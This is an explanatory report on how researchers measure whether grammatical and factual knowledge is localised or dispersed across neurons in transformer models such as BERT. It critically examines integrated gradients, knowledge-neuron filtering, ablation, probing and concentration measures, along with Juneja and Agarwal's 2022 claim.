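# Is grammatical knowledge more dispersed than factual knowledge in transformer networks?

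## What do "localised" and "dispersed" mean for a transformer?

Nearly every large language model in use today is a transformer, a type of neural network. These models pick up both grammar and facts by learning to predict words across very large amounts of text. For example, they come to give "The cats annoy Tim" a higher probability than "The cats annoys Tim", and to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

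Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have tried to locate each kind of knowledge. Some results point to a few components, others to many. Juneja and Agarwal (2022), in *Finding patterns in Knowledge Attribution for Transformers*, reported that grammatical knowledge is far more dispersed than factual knowledge in a version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Some later findings support this claim, and others count against it. The meaning of the claim depends on which parts of the network one counts and what one accepts as evidence that a part "holds" knowledge.

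### The transformer block

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, or layers (12 in the BERT model Juneja and Agarwal used). Each block has an attention part and an MLP part.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, several attention heads compute weights over the tokens in the text and bring in a weighted mix of their information. This is how the vector at a verb can come to encode that its subject, several words back, is plural. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward layer) transforms the vector at each token separately.

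Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it. If r is the running vector at one token, a block does this:

r ← r + Attention(r, vectors at other tokens)

r ← r + MLP(r)

The sketch leaves out some rescaling steps, whose position varies between models. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Every component adds its output to this vector, so the input to any component is the sum of what earlier components produced. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes this for most transformers that predict text from left to right. The model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

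It makes sense to ask about localisation because a transformer adds its components' outputs together. One component can raise the score for "Paris" a lot, or two hundred can each raise it a little, and the final probability may be the same.

### MLP neurons as key-value memories

An MLP has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first widens the vector from d numbers, typically to 4d according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and the second brings it back to d. At that size, the two matrices hold 8d² weights. Attention holds 4d², so the MLP has about two thirds of the weights in each block.

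Each of the intermediate numbers is the activation of one MLP neuron. Write x for the incoming vector, kᵢ for the weights leading into neuron i, vᵢ for the weights leading out of it, and f for the non-linear function. Leaving out constant terms,

mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

A neuron therefore measures how well the input matches kᵢ and adds vᵢ to the residual stream in proportion to the match. This has the form of a lookup, with kᵢ as the key and vᵢ as the value. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces this observation to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017. But claims about knowledge in neurons usually start from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which examined what a trained model stores in these memories.

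They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer and 65,536 in all, and sampled ten neurons per layer. For each sampled neuron, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Surface patterns, such as a particular final word, dominated layers 1 to 9, and patterns of meaning or topic became more common in the higher layers.

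The values showed a weaker pattern. Geva and colleagues converted each vᵢ into a ranking of possible next words. One neuron in layer 15 ranked "part" first, and 92% of its 50 strongest triggers continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". Such agreement was rare. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger for at most about 3.5% of neurons, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers, the rate was close to zero.

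The same experiments suggest that the model combines many neurons to make each prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, so at least four hundred of them. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top word did match its layer's, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. This is only weak evidence that grammatical words have their own neurons, since such words make up a large share of any English text.

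The key-value reading alone leaves open whether facts are localised, because a memory whose output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries could hold a given fact in one entry or in all of them. Geva and colleagues also studied only one model. They expected the pattern to carry over to BERT but left others to test this. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, dispute the word "knowledge" itself. They grant that MLP weights may hold complex, interpretable patterns, but call them "token expression patterns" and deny that they amount to knowledge.

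### How researchers test for grammar and for facts

Since nobody can inspect a network's knowledge directly, both kinds get their working definition from a test.

The test for grammar is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one feature, only one of which is grammatical. Niu and colleagues give the example "Carl cures those/*that horses", where the asterisk marks the ungrammatical choice. It comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a collection built from templates written by linguists. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 phenomena that range from agreement to the placement of words like "ever". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. With BERT, which fills in blanks, a researcher can instead hide the word in question and compare the probabilities of "those" and "that". Neither method requires training an extra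 classifier on top of the model, so the grammatical knowledge being measured cannot come from the test itself.

The scores show that grammatical knowledge is not uniform. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, got 93.3% of the pairs right for determiner–noun agreement (as in "those horses") but only 70.6% for island effects, the restrictions that rule out questions like "Which is John fixing bikes?". Individual humans scored 92.2% and 84.9% respectively.

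BLiMP's templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both members of a pair are equally odd, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. That seems right for scoring. But *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises the sentences for having little structural variety, which matters more for localisation. A neuron that stands out across 1,000 sentences from one template might be responding to the grammatical rule or only to the template.

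The usual test for a fact is a prompt with a gap, such as "The capital of France is [MASK]". A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and object (France, capital, Paris). *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 such prompt patterns for 38 relations. It includes several wordings of each relation because one correct completion is weak evidence that a model has stored the fact. With one standard wording per relation, the larger of the standard BERT models ranked the right answer first for 48.1% of facts. It was right under every wording for only 29.5%, even with its choices limited to plausible answers for the relation. A unit that matters for a single prompt may therefore be related to the phrasing rather than to the fact itself.

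Juneja and Agarwal use one sentence to show both kinds of test:

"Sarah was visiting [MASK1], the capital [MASK2] France"

Filling the first gap with "Paris" takes factual knowledge, and filling the second with "of" takes what they call grammatical knowledge. They add a third kind, relational knowledge, which the model needs to recognise that the sentence calls for a capital. The example is useful but imperfect, because "capital of" is a frequent phrase and a model could supply "of" from word co-occurrence with no knowledge of English syntax.

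A minimal pair offers two candidates, so guessing is right half the time, while a fact prompt has as many candidates as the relation has possible answers. A BLiMP set tests one rule with a thousand sentences that use different words, while the ParaRel prompts for a single fact all keep the same subject and answer. Comparing the number of neurons behind a rule with the number behind a fact therefore means comparing things of different sizes.

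Mahowald and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction, from cognitive science, between formal competence (knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns) and functional competence (the ability to understand and use language in the world). They draw on evidence that the brain regions that respond to language are distinct from those that handle reasoning. Hanna and colleagues, summarising this work, class subject-verb agreement as formal and factual knowledge as functional. The distinction only partly matches the one between grammar and facts, because formal competence also includes word structure and parts of word meaning, and functional competence also includes logic, social reasoning and keeping track of a story.

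### What counts as localised

In this report, knowledge is localised if it depends mostly on a few units, and dispersed if it depends on many units, none of which contributes a large share. Whether knowledge counts as localised can depend on the choice of unit, such as an MLP neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Suppose a model's grasp of some rule depends on 600 neurons that are all in layer 8. The rule is then as localised as possible when measured by layer, but dispersed when measured by neuron. If it depended instead on one neuron in each of 16 layers, it would be localised by neuron and dispersed by layer. Neurons may not be the natural unit, because a network can encode more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons, which researchers call superposition.

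"Depends on" is also ambiguous. An August 2026 survey of the localisation literature, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes three properties that researchers have called localisation.

*Representational* localisation means that one can read the information off a few units. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier on the activations of ten neurons to predict whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If it works, those neurons contain the information, but many other places may contain it too, and the model may not use it. The survey cites Sharma and Le (2026), who found that language models strongly encoded demographic information in early layers, while interventions on it had measurable effects mostly in later ones.

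*Causal* localisation means that intervening on a few units changes the model's behaviour. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, a researcher sets one neuron's activation to zero, and if the model can then no longer recall a country's capital, the neuron played a part in recalling it. They warn that zero can be an abnormal value for a neuron, in which case the damage may come from the abnormality. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the causal importance of MLP layers to a fact gave almost no guide to which layer was best for rewriting it. They scored each layer by how much restoring its normal activations helped the model recall the fact after they had corrupted the input, then tried rewriting the fact in each layer's weights.

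*Editable* localisation means that changing a few of the model's parameters changes the knowledge and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. A successful edit is weak evidence about where the knowledge was beforehand. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2024) searched for the best possible edits at given locations and found that edits at random locations could be as effective as adjusting the full model. They conclude that a successful edit gives little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. As the survey points out, they altered activations, not stored weights, so their result bears on editable localisation by analogy. But the reasoning seems to carry over, because changing a few weights near the output could make a model answer "Rome" while everything in earlier layers that used to produce "Paris" stayed intact.

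Dispersal is harder to establish than localisation in any of these senses. If silencing a neuron changes nothing, the knowledge might be spread thinly over thousands of neurons, or another neuron might do the same job. A fair comparison of grammar with facts must use the same sense of "dispersed" and the same units for both. The survey does not claim that the three properties are independent, and they may coincide for much knowledge, but it found no study that had rigorously measured all three together.

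## How is dispersion measured?

To measure dispersion, researchers score each unit's contribution to an answer, then check whether a few units account for most of the total or many share it. In the studies that started this debate, the unit is the MLP neuron. The smaller of the standard BERT models has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 36,864 in all, so any claim about its dispersion depends on tens of thousands of scores and the rule used to summarise them.

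### Integrated gradients

Most of the attribution scores come from integrated gradients, a method Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for neural networks in general. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) applied it to MLP neurons in BERT.

A gradient is a slope: how fast the probability of "Paris" rises as one neuron's activation increases slightly. The slope at a single point can mislead. If the model is already 99% sure of "Paris", the probability has almost no room left to rise, and a neuron that did most of the work can have a slope near zero. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post that defends integrated gradients, starts from this kind of difficulty: the relationships inside a network are mostly non-linear, and simple counterexamples defeat simple measures of their strength. The remedy is to turn activations down to zero,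 bring them back up in steps, and add up the slopes along the way. If aᵢ is neuron i's normal activation and F is the output, then

scoreᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ, with activations at α times their normal values) dα

Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

The formula can mean two different things, depending on which activations the researcher scales. Suppose it is neuron i alone. Write F(t) for the output when neuron i has activation t and the rest of the model runs as usual. As α goes from 0 to 1, t goes from 0 to aᵢ, and the integral adds up every change in F on the way:

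scoreᵢ = F(aᵢ) − F(0)

That is the output with the neuron minus the output without it. Apart from the small error from using 20 steps, the researcher could get the same number by setting the neuron to zero and running the model once more.

Now suppose the researcher scales every neuron in a layer together. Write G(α) for the output when the whole layer is at α times its normal activations. By the chain rule, the slope of G is the sum over neurons of aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ, so adding up the scores gives

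Σᵢ scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ G′(α) dα = G(1) − G(0)

The scores for a layer sum to the change in output when all its neurons go from zero to their normal activations. Each score is therefore a neuron's share of that change, rather than the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

A toy layer shows how much the two versions can differ. It has two neurons, both with activation 1, and its output goes from 0 to 1 as the layer is switched on.

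| Output | Meaning | Scores, scaling each neuron alone | Scores, scaling both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a₁ + a₂)/2 | each supplies half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(1, a₁ + a₂) | either is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| a₁ × a₂ | both are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Scaling the neurons one at a time assigns no credit when either neuron is enough, even though the layer produces the whole answer, and twice the total credit when both are necessary. Joint scaling always assigns exactly the total, but its scores are the same in all three rows, so they cannot show whether the neurons are redundant or indispensable.

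Run times suggest that both Dai and colleagues and Juneja and Agarwal used joint scaling in practice, although the formula in Dai and colleagues' paper scales one neuron at a time. Juneja and Agarwal's formula scales the whole set of inputs from zero together. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds to process a fact with nine prompts. Scaling 36,864 neurons singly, in 20 steps for each prompt, would take about 6.6 million gradient computations. That is half a million a second, which is implausible for BERT on the hardware of the time. Scaling one layer at a time takes only 2,160. Juneja and Agarwal ran *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication from EleutherAI, whose documentation estimates "a day or so" on a good graphics processor for the entire ParaRel collection. Scaling each neuron separately would require well over a hundred billion gradient computations in that time. The scores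 behind the claim about grammar are therefore almost certainly shares of a joint total, probably a layer's, and should not be read as predictions of what happens when a neuron is removed.

The sum property holds within a layer but not across the network. Layers run one after another, so if a neuron in layer 8 contributes to "Paris" by activating a neuron in layer 10, both neurons' scores include the same effect. Scores can also be negative, so a layer with large positive and large negative scores may have a total near zero. A layer's average score is its total divided by 3,072, so a plot of layer averages shows how much each layer contributes, but not how many of its neurons account for that contribution.

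The result also depends on which output is measured. Dai and colleagues use the probability of the right answer, while Juneja and Agarwal describe using its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Neurons' contributions to a logit add up neatly, but their effects on the probability do not. Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first word has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises that probability to 0.20. Doubling the neuron's contribution to each logit raises it to 0.64, more than tripling the gain in probability.

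If the output is the probability of the answer, a layer's scores cannot sum to more than the probability the model originally gave that answer. "The capital of France is" has one good completion, but a sentence missing its plural verb may have hundreds, so a model with flawless grammar can still give the tested verb a probability of only a few per cent. All the scores will then be small, even if only a few neurons produce them. Using the difference between the logits of "are" and "is" avoids most of this problem because it leaves out the other possible verbs.

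Dai and colleagues also score neurons only at the masked token, where the model makes its prediction. They don't score MLP activity at other tokens, such as "France" or a plural subject six words earlier, even though its effects reach the masked token through attention.

Other methods trade accuracy for speed. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga) changed neurons' activations one at a time and found that output probabilities responded roughly linearly. If this held all the way down to zero, one gradient would do as well as 20. Yu and Ananiadou use no gradients. They add a neuron's output to the residual stream at its own layer, convert the result straight into word probabilities, and take the increase in the log of the right word's probability as the score. This takes little enough compute to run on Llama-7B, which has about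 350,000 MLP neurons. But because it skips all the later layers, it misses neurons that work by activating other neurons, and Yu and Ananiadou need a separate score to find those. A method that counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output will tend to find fewer neurons, and in later layers, than one that also counts its effects through other neurons.

### The knowledge-neuron filter

Since a high score on one prompt may reflect its wording, Dai and colleagues look for neurons that score highly across several wordings:

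1. They collect prompts for one fact. Their version of ParaRel has 34 relations, with between eight and nine wordings each on average.
2. They score every neuron on every prompt.
3. On each prompt, they keep the neurons that score above 20% of that prompt's top score.
4. They keep the neurons that pass on more than 70% of the prompts, then move this second threshold up or down in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact, within the relation, lies between 2 and 5.

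Because of the last step, the figure of two to five neurons per fact partly reflects how the procedure was set up. If the typical fact had depended on 50 neurons, the procedure would have raised the threshold until only a handful were left. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues ran the same filter with each neuron's raw activation in place of its attribution score. They got 3.96 neurons per fact, against 4.13 with integrated gradients, yet zeroing the baseline's neurons made almost no difference to the answers. The count therefore means little, and the evidence for localisation has to come from whether intervening on the surviving neurons changes the answers and whether different facts share them, because the filter does not fix either in advance.

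The 20% rule is also a problem because the cut-off depends only on the top-scoring neuron. Suppose one neuron scores 1.0 and twenty others score 0.15 each. The cut-off is 0.2, so only one neuron passes, although the other twenty account for three quarters of the total score. If the top neuron had scored 0.5, the cut-off would have been 0.1 and all 21 would have passed. Users of the method also choose different thresholds. The worked example in EleutherAI's documentation sets the cut-off at 30% of the top score and uses half of the prompts as the threshold for keeping a neuron, so its counts are not comparable with Dai and colleagues'.

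The choice of prompts determines what the filter removes. Dai and colleagues want it to discard information such as syntax and word choice. This makes sense for facts, because if the wording varies and the fact stays the same, neurons that respond to the wording should drop out. Using the filter on grammar requires the reverse, keeping the rule fixed and varying the words, as Niu and colleagues do with BLiMP sentences. In both cases, the filter keeps neurons that respond to anything the prompts have in common, including things the researchers didn't intend. EleutherAI's example lists seven prompts for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, including "The eiffel tower is situated in [MASK]" and one about the most populous city in France. A neuron that promotes the word "Paris" whenever France is the topic would pass the filter on all seven. The project's to-do list includes adding negative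 examples, prompts that express a different fact in the same way, which would help to separate such neurons from those specific to the fact.

Niu and colleagues partly avoid the built-in count by also reporting how many neurons pass the original 70% threshold and where the threshold ends up after the adjustment. Both numbers can differ freely between facts and rules, so they allow a fairer comparison. But they still mix concentration with agreement between prompts. If a model relied on a different single neuron for each wording of a fact, no neuron would reach 70% and the count would be zero. If it relied equally on the same 40 neurons for every wording, the count would be 40.

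### Ablation curves

Attribution scores are estimates, and the direct way to check them is to remove the neurons. *Knowledge Neuron Suppression*, a coding tutorial, demonstrates this with a single neuron. It gives BERT the sentence "Raymond is selling [MASK] sketches" and records the probabilities of "this", "that", "these", "those" and two other words. It then sets the activation of neuron 1094 in layer 9 to zero at the masked position, runs the model again, and prints the percentage change in each word's probability. A large percentage change may not affect the model's choice between "these" and "this", since even a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 is a 50% drop.

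An ablation curve extends this to many neurons. The researcher ranks the neurons by some score, removes the top one, then the top two, ten and hundred, and plots performance against the number removed. The curve falls steeply and then flattens if the knowledge is localised, and falls slowly if it is dispersed. A second curve, for randomly chosen neurons, shows how much damage to expect from removing that many neurons. A third, for the same ranked neurons on an unrelated task, shows whether they matter for this knowledge specifically or for language in general. Yu and Ananiadou use a single point on such a curve to compare scoring methods. They zero the ten neurons that each method ranks highest and see which choice reduces performance most.

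The curve depends on how well the method ranks neurons. If removing a method's top 50 neurons halves the model's accuracy, then 50 neurons are enough to do so, but a better ranking might have done it with five. A gradual curve may therefore mean that the knowledge is dispersed or that the method ranked the neurons poorly. This ambiguity is a particular problem when researchers use a method developed for facts to study grammar.

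Removal experiments are also limited because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, they identify units that are necessary for a behaviour without showing that they are sufficient for it. If a rule needs a hundred neurons to work together, removing any one of them breaks it, so the rule looks localised. If a hundred neurons each hold a complete copy of a fact, the fact survives 99 removals and looks dispersed, though any one neuron could supply it. The opposite experiment silences everything except the top k neurons and measures how large k must be for the behaviour to return. It takes a hundred neurons to restore the rule and one to restore the fact. Both experiments are needed to distinguish these cases from knowledge that many neurons each support a little. Research on circuits includes both tests, since a circuit must break the task when removed and perform it when left alone.

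Backup components cause a milder form of the problem with copies and are harder to notice. Later layers read the residual stream after the ablation has changed it. If a neuron in layer 8 normally supplies plural information, a component in layer 10 that would otherwise have contributed little may compensate for its removal. The measured loss is then smaller than the neuron's contribution, so the neuron looks unimportant. Removing groups of neurons together can expose this if the group includes the backup.

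Zeroing can also exaggerate a neuron's importance, because zero may be an abnormal value for it, as Hanna and colleagues warn. This problem seems minor for a single MLP neuron, because most such neurons are near zero much of the time. It is more serious for a neuron that is almost always strongly active, and for curves made by zeroing hundreds of neurons at once. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero has the same problem, because it runs the model at a series of unusual activations between zero and the neuron's actual value.

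Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a dataset. This disrupts the model less than zeroing, but a neuron that is at 0 half the time and at 6 the other half has an average of 3, a value it never takes. Activation patching takes the replacement from another real sentence. To study agreement, for example, one could run the model on "The key on the cabinet", record a neuron's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The keys on the cabinet". If the model now prefers "is", the neuron carries grammatical number. Patching detects only neurons that differ between singular and plural, whereas zeroing also detects those the model needs to produce any verb, so the same rule will usually look more dispersed under zeroing. A fair comparison would use patching for facts too, for example by inserting activations from a sentence about Italy into one about France.

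### Activation contrasts and probes

The two remaining methods start from what neurons respond to. One of them, selection by activation contrast, comes from neuroscience. Researchers located the brain's language areas by measuring which regions respond more to well-formed sentences than to lists of non-words. The equivalent for a transformer is to run it on two sets of text, compute each neuron's average activation on each set, divide the difference between the averages by its statistical uncertainty, and keep the neurons with the largest results.

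The contrast is essential because a neuron with high activation on one kind of text may be active on all text. The neurons that Dai and colleagues' baseline picked for their raw activation averaged 2.47 on text that mentioned both halves of the fact and 2.24 on random text. A contrast can also be too broad. Sentences and lists of non-words differ in grammar, but also in vocabulary, meaning and familiarity, and a neuron might respond to any of these. Minimal pairs differ in far fewer ways. Even then, a neuron that responds to plurals may not influence the verb, so researchers usually ablate the selected neurons to test their effect.

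Contrast selection is a poor way to count neurons. A rule such as "keep the top 1%" selects 369 of BERT's 36,864 neurons for every task. At the usual 5% level, about 1,800 neurons would pass a test of statistical significance by chance, and with enough sentences even a tiny difference becomes significant.

Sparse probing measures how localised a representation is by counting the neurons a classifier needs to read it. The researcher trains a simple classifier on k promising neurons, tests it on new sentences, then repeats this with a larger k. If one neuron gives nearly the same accuracy as a thousand, the information is available in a very compact form.

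A probe's classifier may detect information that the model doesn't use. The result might also reflect what the classifier learned from its own training examples rather than what is in the model, a concern Niu and colleagues raise about earlier work that probed BERT. To test whether other neurons hold the same information, one can discard the ten best neurons and train the classifier again. If it stays about as accurate, the information is spread across many neurons.

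Probing also tends to make facts look more dispersed than grammar. Grammatical number in English has two values, which a cut-off on a single neuron's activation can separate. To distinguish two hundred capital cities, one neuron would need two hundred distinguishable levels of activation. A probe will therefore nearly always need more neurons for capitals than for number, however the model stores them. Asking a yes-or-no question about each fact ("is the answer Paris?") makes the comparison fairer.

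### Turning scores into a measure of concentration

The simplest summary is the maximum score, which Juneja and Agarwal used to compare grammar with facts. A high maximum shows that some neuron matters a lot, but when the maximum is low, the total may be small or a large total may be spread thinly. Counting the neurons above a threshold measures dispersion more directly, though the count depends on the threshold.

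The participation ratio needs no threshold. For non-negative scores s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

PR = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

If n neurons have equal scores and the rest have zero, PR is n, so it is 1 when only one neuron has a nonzero score. If the n scores are unequal, PR falls between 1 and n and can be read as the effective number of contributing neurons. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change PR. Economists use its inverse to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

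Three invented sets of scores show why this matters:

| Scores | Maximum | Total | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.67 |
| 0.10 six times | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 |

The scores 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15 sum to 0.60 and their squares sum to 0.135, so their participation ratio is 0.60²/0.135, or 2.67. Dividing all three scores by three lowers the maximum from 0.30 to 0.10 but doesn't change the participation ratio. Six scores of 0.10 have the same maximum of 0.10, but their participation ratio is 6. So if the maximum is 0.30 for a fact and 0.10 for a grammatical rule, the maximum alone doesn't show whether the rule involves more neurons or just smaller effects.

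The participation ratio (PR) has weaknesses too. Attribution scores can be negative, and the researcher has to drop the negative ones or take absolute values, which can give quite different results. PR is also sensitive to a long tail of tiny scores. If one neuron scores 1 and the rest score 0, PR is 1, but if 36,000 others each score 0.0001, PR rises to 21. That tail might be real, which would mean the knowledge is more dispersed than it looked, or it might be noise from the 20-step approximation. PR is the same in both cases, so it helps to compute it for a control task.

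PR also depends on whether the researcher averages the scores over prompts before or after computing it. Suppose ten prompts each depend on a different single neuron. PR is 1 if it is computed for each prompt separately, but 10 if it is computed from the averaged scores. Because the sentences that test a rule have less in common than the prompts for a fact, averaging first could make grammar look dispersed even if each sentence relied on very few neurons.

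Niu and colleagues propose a measure that captures this agreement between prompts. They treat the scores for each of n prompts as a vector, with one entry per neuron, and scale every vector to length 1. They then place the vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its largest singular value, σ₁. Its square shows how much of the whole collection lies along one common direction. Since the n vectors all have length 1, σ₁² is n if they all point the same way and 1 if they are all at right angles. Rescaling to run from 0 to 1 gives

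R² = (σ₁² − 1)/(n − 1)

For two prompts with non-negative scores, this is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If every pair among n prompts has the same cosine, R² equals that cosine.

R², which Niu and colleagues present as a measure of localisation with the advantage of needing no thresholds, is better understood as a measure of consistency across prompts. It would be 1, its maximum, if every prompt spread its score evenly over all 36,864 neurons, which is the greatest possible dispersion, and 0 if every prompt relied on one neuron of its own. A high value shows that the prompts use the same neurons, but not how many. R² also depends on how varied the prompts are, so BLiMP's uniform templates could raise it in a way that ParaRel's rewordings would not.

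## Where does the claim that grammar is more dispersed come from?

The claim comes from a single preprint, which Juneja and Agarwal of Delhi Technological University posted on 3 May 2022 and revised the next day. Its record lists no journal or conference version. Most of the paper is about facts, and it compares them with grammar only in a short passage near the end that relies on two numbers.

Juneja and Agarwal used integrated gradients to score the neurons of a multilingual BERT with the same number of layers and MLP neurons as the smaller English BERT.

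### The results for facts

The paper uses three facts: Paris is the capital of France, Berlin is the capital of Germany, and cows eat grass. Each fact has seven English prompts, and the fact about Paris has two more sets of seven, one in English and one in French.

For the two capitals, the average score was close to zero in the early layers, peaked around layers 7 to 9 and turned strongly negative in the last few. The highest score of any single neuron kept rising towards the last layers. Juneja and Agarwal infer that the last layers store many different facts, so a few neurons there make "Paris" more likely while most of the others make other words more likely.

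They then asked whether these neurons encode the particular fact or the relation "capital of". For each fact, they kept the neurons that passed a threshold on more than half of the prompts, and they measured the overlap between the sets for France and Germany. The overlap was high at very low thresholds, when nearly every neuron passes. It fell as the threshold rose, then increased again at thresholds between about 0.1 and 0.25. The overlap between the sets for France and the cow showed no such increase. Most of the shared neurons were in layers 7 to 10. They conclude that the middle layers (6 to 9) detect that the sentence calls for a capital and the last layers (10 to 12) determine which one.

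The bump has other possible explanations. The French and German prompts share wording, such as "[MASK] is the most populous city in", and the answer to both is a city. The cow prompts are worded differently, and their answers aren't cities. Neurons that respond to any sentence with a missing city would produce the same bump. Prompts about people's birthplaces could have tested for this.

The French prompts partly address the worry about wording. Their neurons overlapped with those for the English prompts about as much as two English sets overlapped with each other, though at a threshold of about 0.5 the two languages shared no neurons. Juneja and Agarwal take the similarity as evidence that the model represents a fact the same way in both languages. But "Paris" is spelled the same in French and English, so a neuron that simply promotes that word would appear in both sets. A city whose name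 differs between the languages, such as "London" and "Londres", would have made a stricter test.

### The results for agreement

For grammar, Juneja and Agarwal used sentences from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018), which aimed to test agreement without help from meaning. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) shows how meaning can help, using an example about dogs playing in a neighbourhood park. A model can tell that the verb should be "bark" rather than "barks" because parks don't bark, without analysing the sentence's structure.

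Gulordava and colleagues therefore took real sentences and replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The English set has 41 real sentences, with nine nonsense versions of each. The sentences cover only two constructions: a verb separated from its subject by an embedded clause, and two verbs joined by a conjunction, as in the example. At least three words separate the verb from the word it must agree with.

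To use these sentences with BERT, Juneja and Agarwal hid the verb, much as Goldberg (2019) had done in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*. They computed attribution scores separately for the right form, here "finds", and the wrong one, "find".

The scores for the right form were almost always higher, beginning as early as the fourth layer. The highest were "around 0.1", compared with "around 0.3" for facts. These two figures are the only evidence for dispersion. In the body of the paper, Juneja and Agarwal write that the gap "probably is an indication" that grammatical knowledge is more dispersed. In the abstract, they call it "far more dispersed", but they give no further evidence to justify the stronger wording.

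The numbers in the text also don't match the paper's plots. The axes run to about 0.03 for facts and 0.012 for agreement, roughly a tenth of the numbers in the text. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, which would affect both numbers and leave the ratio between them unchanged, at somewhere between 2.5 and 3. A second plot of the agreement scores is a bigger problem. It groups the sentences by number of attractors, and its axis runs to 0.04, higher than anything in the plots for facts. Either the top scores in one group exceeded those for facts, or the estimate for that group was so uncertain that its error band extended above them.

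The second possibility seems likely, because few of the sentences have two attractors. Goldberg's version of the set has 311 pairs with no attractor, 63 with one and nine with two. If individual scores varied equally in every group, the confidence interval for nine sentences would be about six times as wide as for 311. Juneja and Agarwal also report that the variation in scores "increases significantly" with the number of attractors, and take this to mean that attractors confuse the model. But if they mean the width of the confidence bands in the plot, much of the increase could come from the groups getting smaller.

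Accuracy gives little sign of confusion either. In Goldberg's tests, the smaller English BERT was right on 84% of pairs with no attractor, 81% with one and 89% (eight out of nine) with two. On naturally occurring sentences, where he had thousands of examples, its accuracy stayed at 96% or 97% with one to four attractors. *Does BERT agree?* (2019), which tested agreement in many languages, found only a slight decline as distracting words increased.

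Finally, Juneja and Agarwal counted the neurons that scored more than half the top score for each sentence. On average, about three to eight neurons per layer supported only one of the two verb forms, and 1 to 1.5 supported both. Even eight in every layer would total only 96 of 36,864 neurons. This is the paper's only direct count for grammar, and it does not suggest that agreement is spread across the network. But the paper has no matching count for facts, so it can't show whether grammar or factual knowledge is more dispersed.

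### Does a lower maximum mean more dispersion?

Juneja and Agarwal applied one method to one model for both kinds of knowledge, which avoids many of the problems of comparing separate studies. Their sentences were also well chosen, because word sequences give almost no help in picking the verb. In Gulordava and colleagues' experiments, a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it got 43.4% of the English nonsense sentences right, while always picking the more common verb form got 42.5%. Their best neural network reached 74.1%, and Goldberg's English BERT got 83% on a slightly different selection. Whatever BERT uses to choose the verb in these sentences is probably closer to syntax than to the meaning of the words.

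The networks may not have a full grasp of syntax. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports the objection that networks may rely on a shortcut, such as giving every verb the number of the first noun. The control was also applied only to the grammar prompts. The prompts for facts kept all their associations, including the Eiffel Tower and the word "France".

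The inference from these scores to dispersion is much weaker than the experimental design. The lower maximum for agreement might only reflect a smaller total, and the paper gives no participation ratio to settle the question. Its plots of layer averages allow a rough check. The averages peak at about 4 millionths for agreement and, as far as one can read from the axes, at roughly 5 to 10 millionths for the two capitals. The layer with the highest average therefore contributed less in total to the verb than to the capital, perhaps by a factor of two, which could explain much of the gap in the maximum scores, and possibly all of it.

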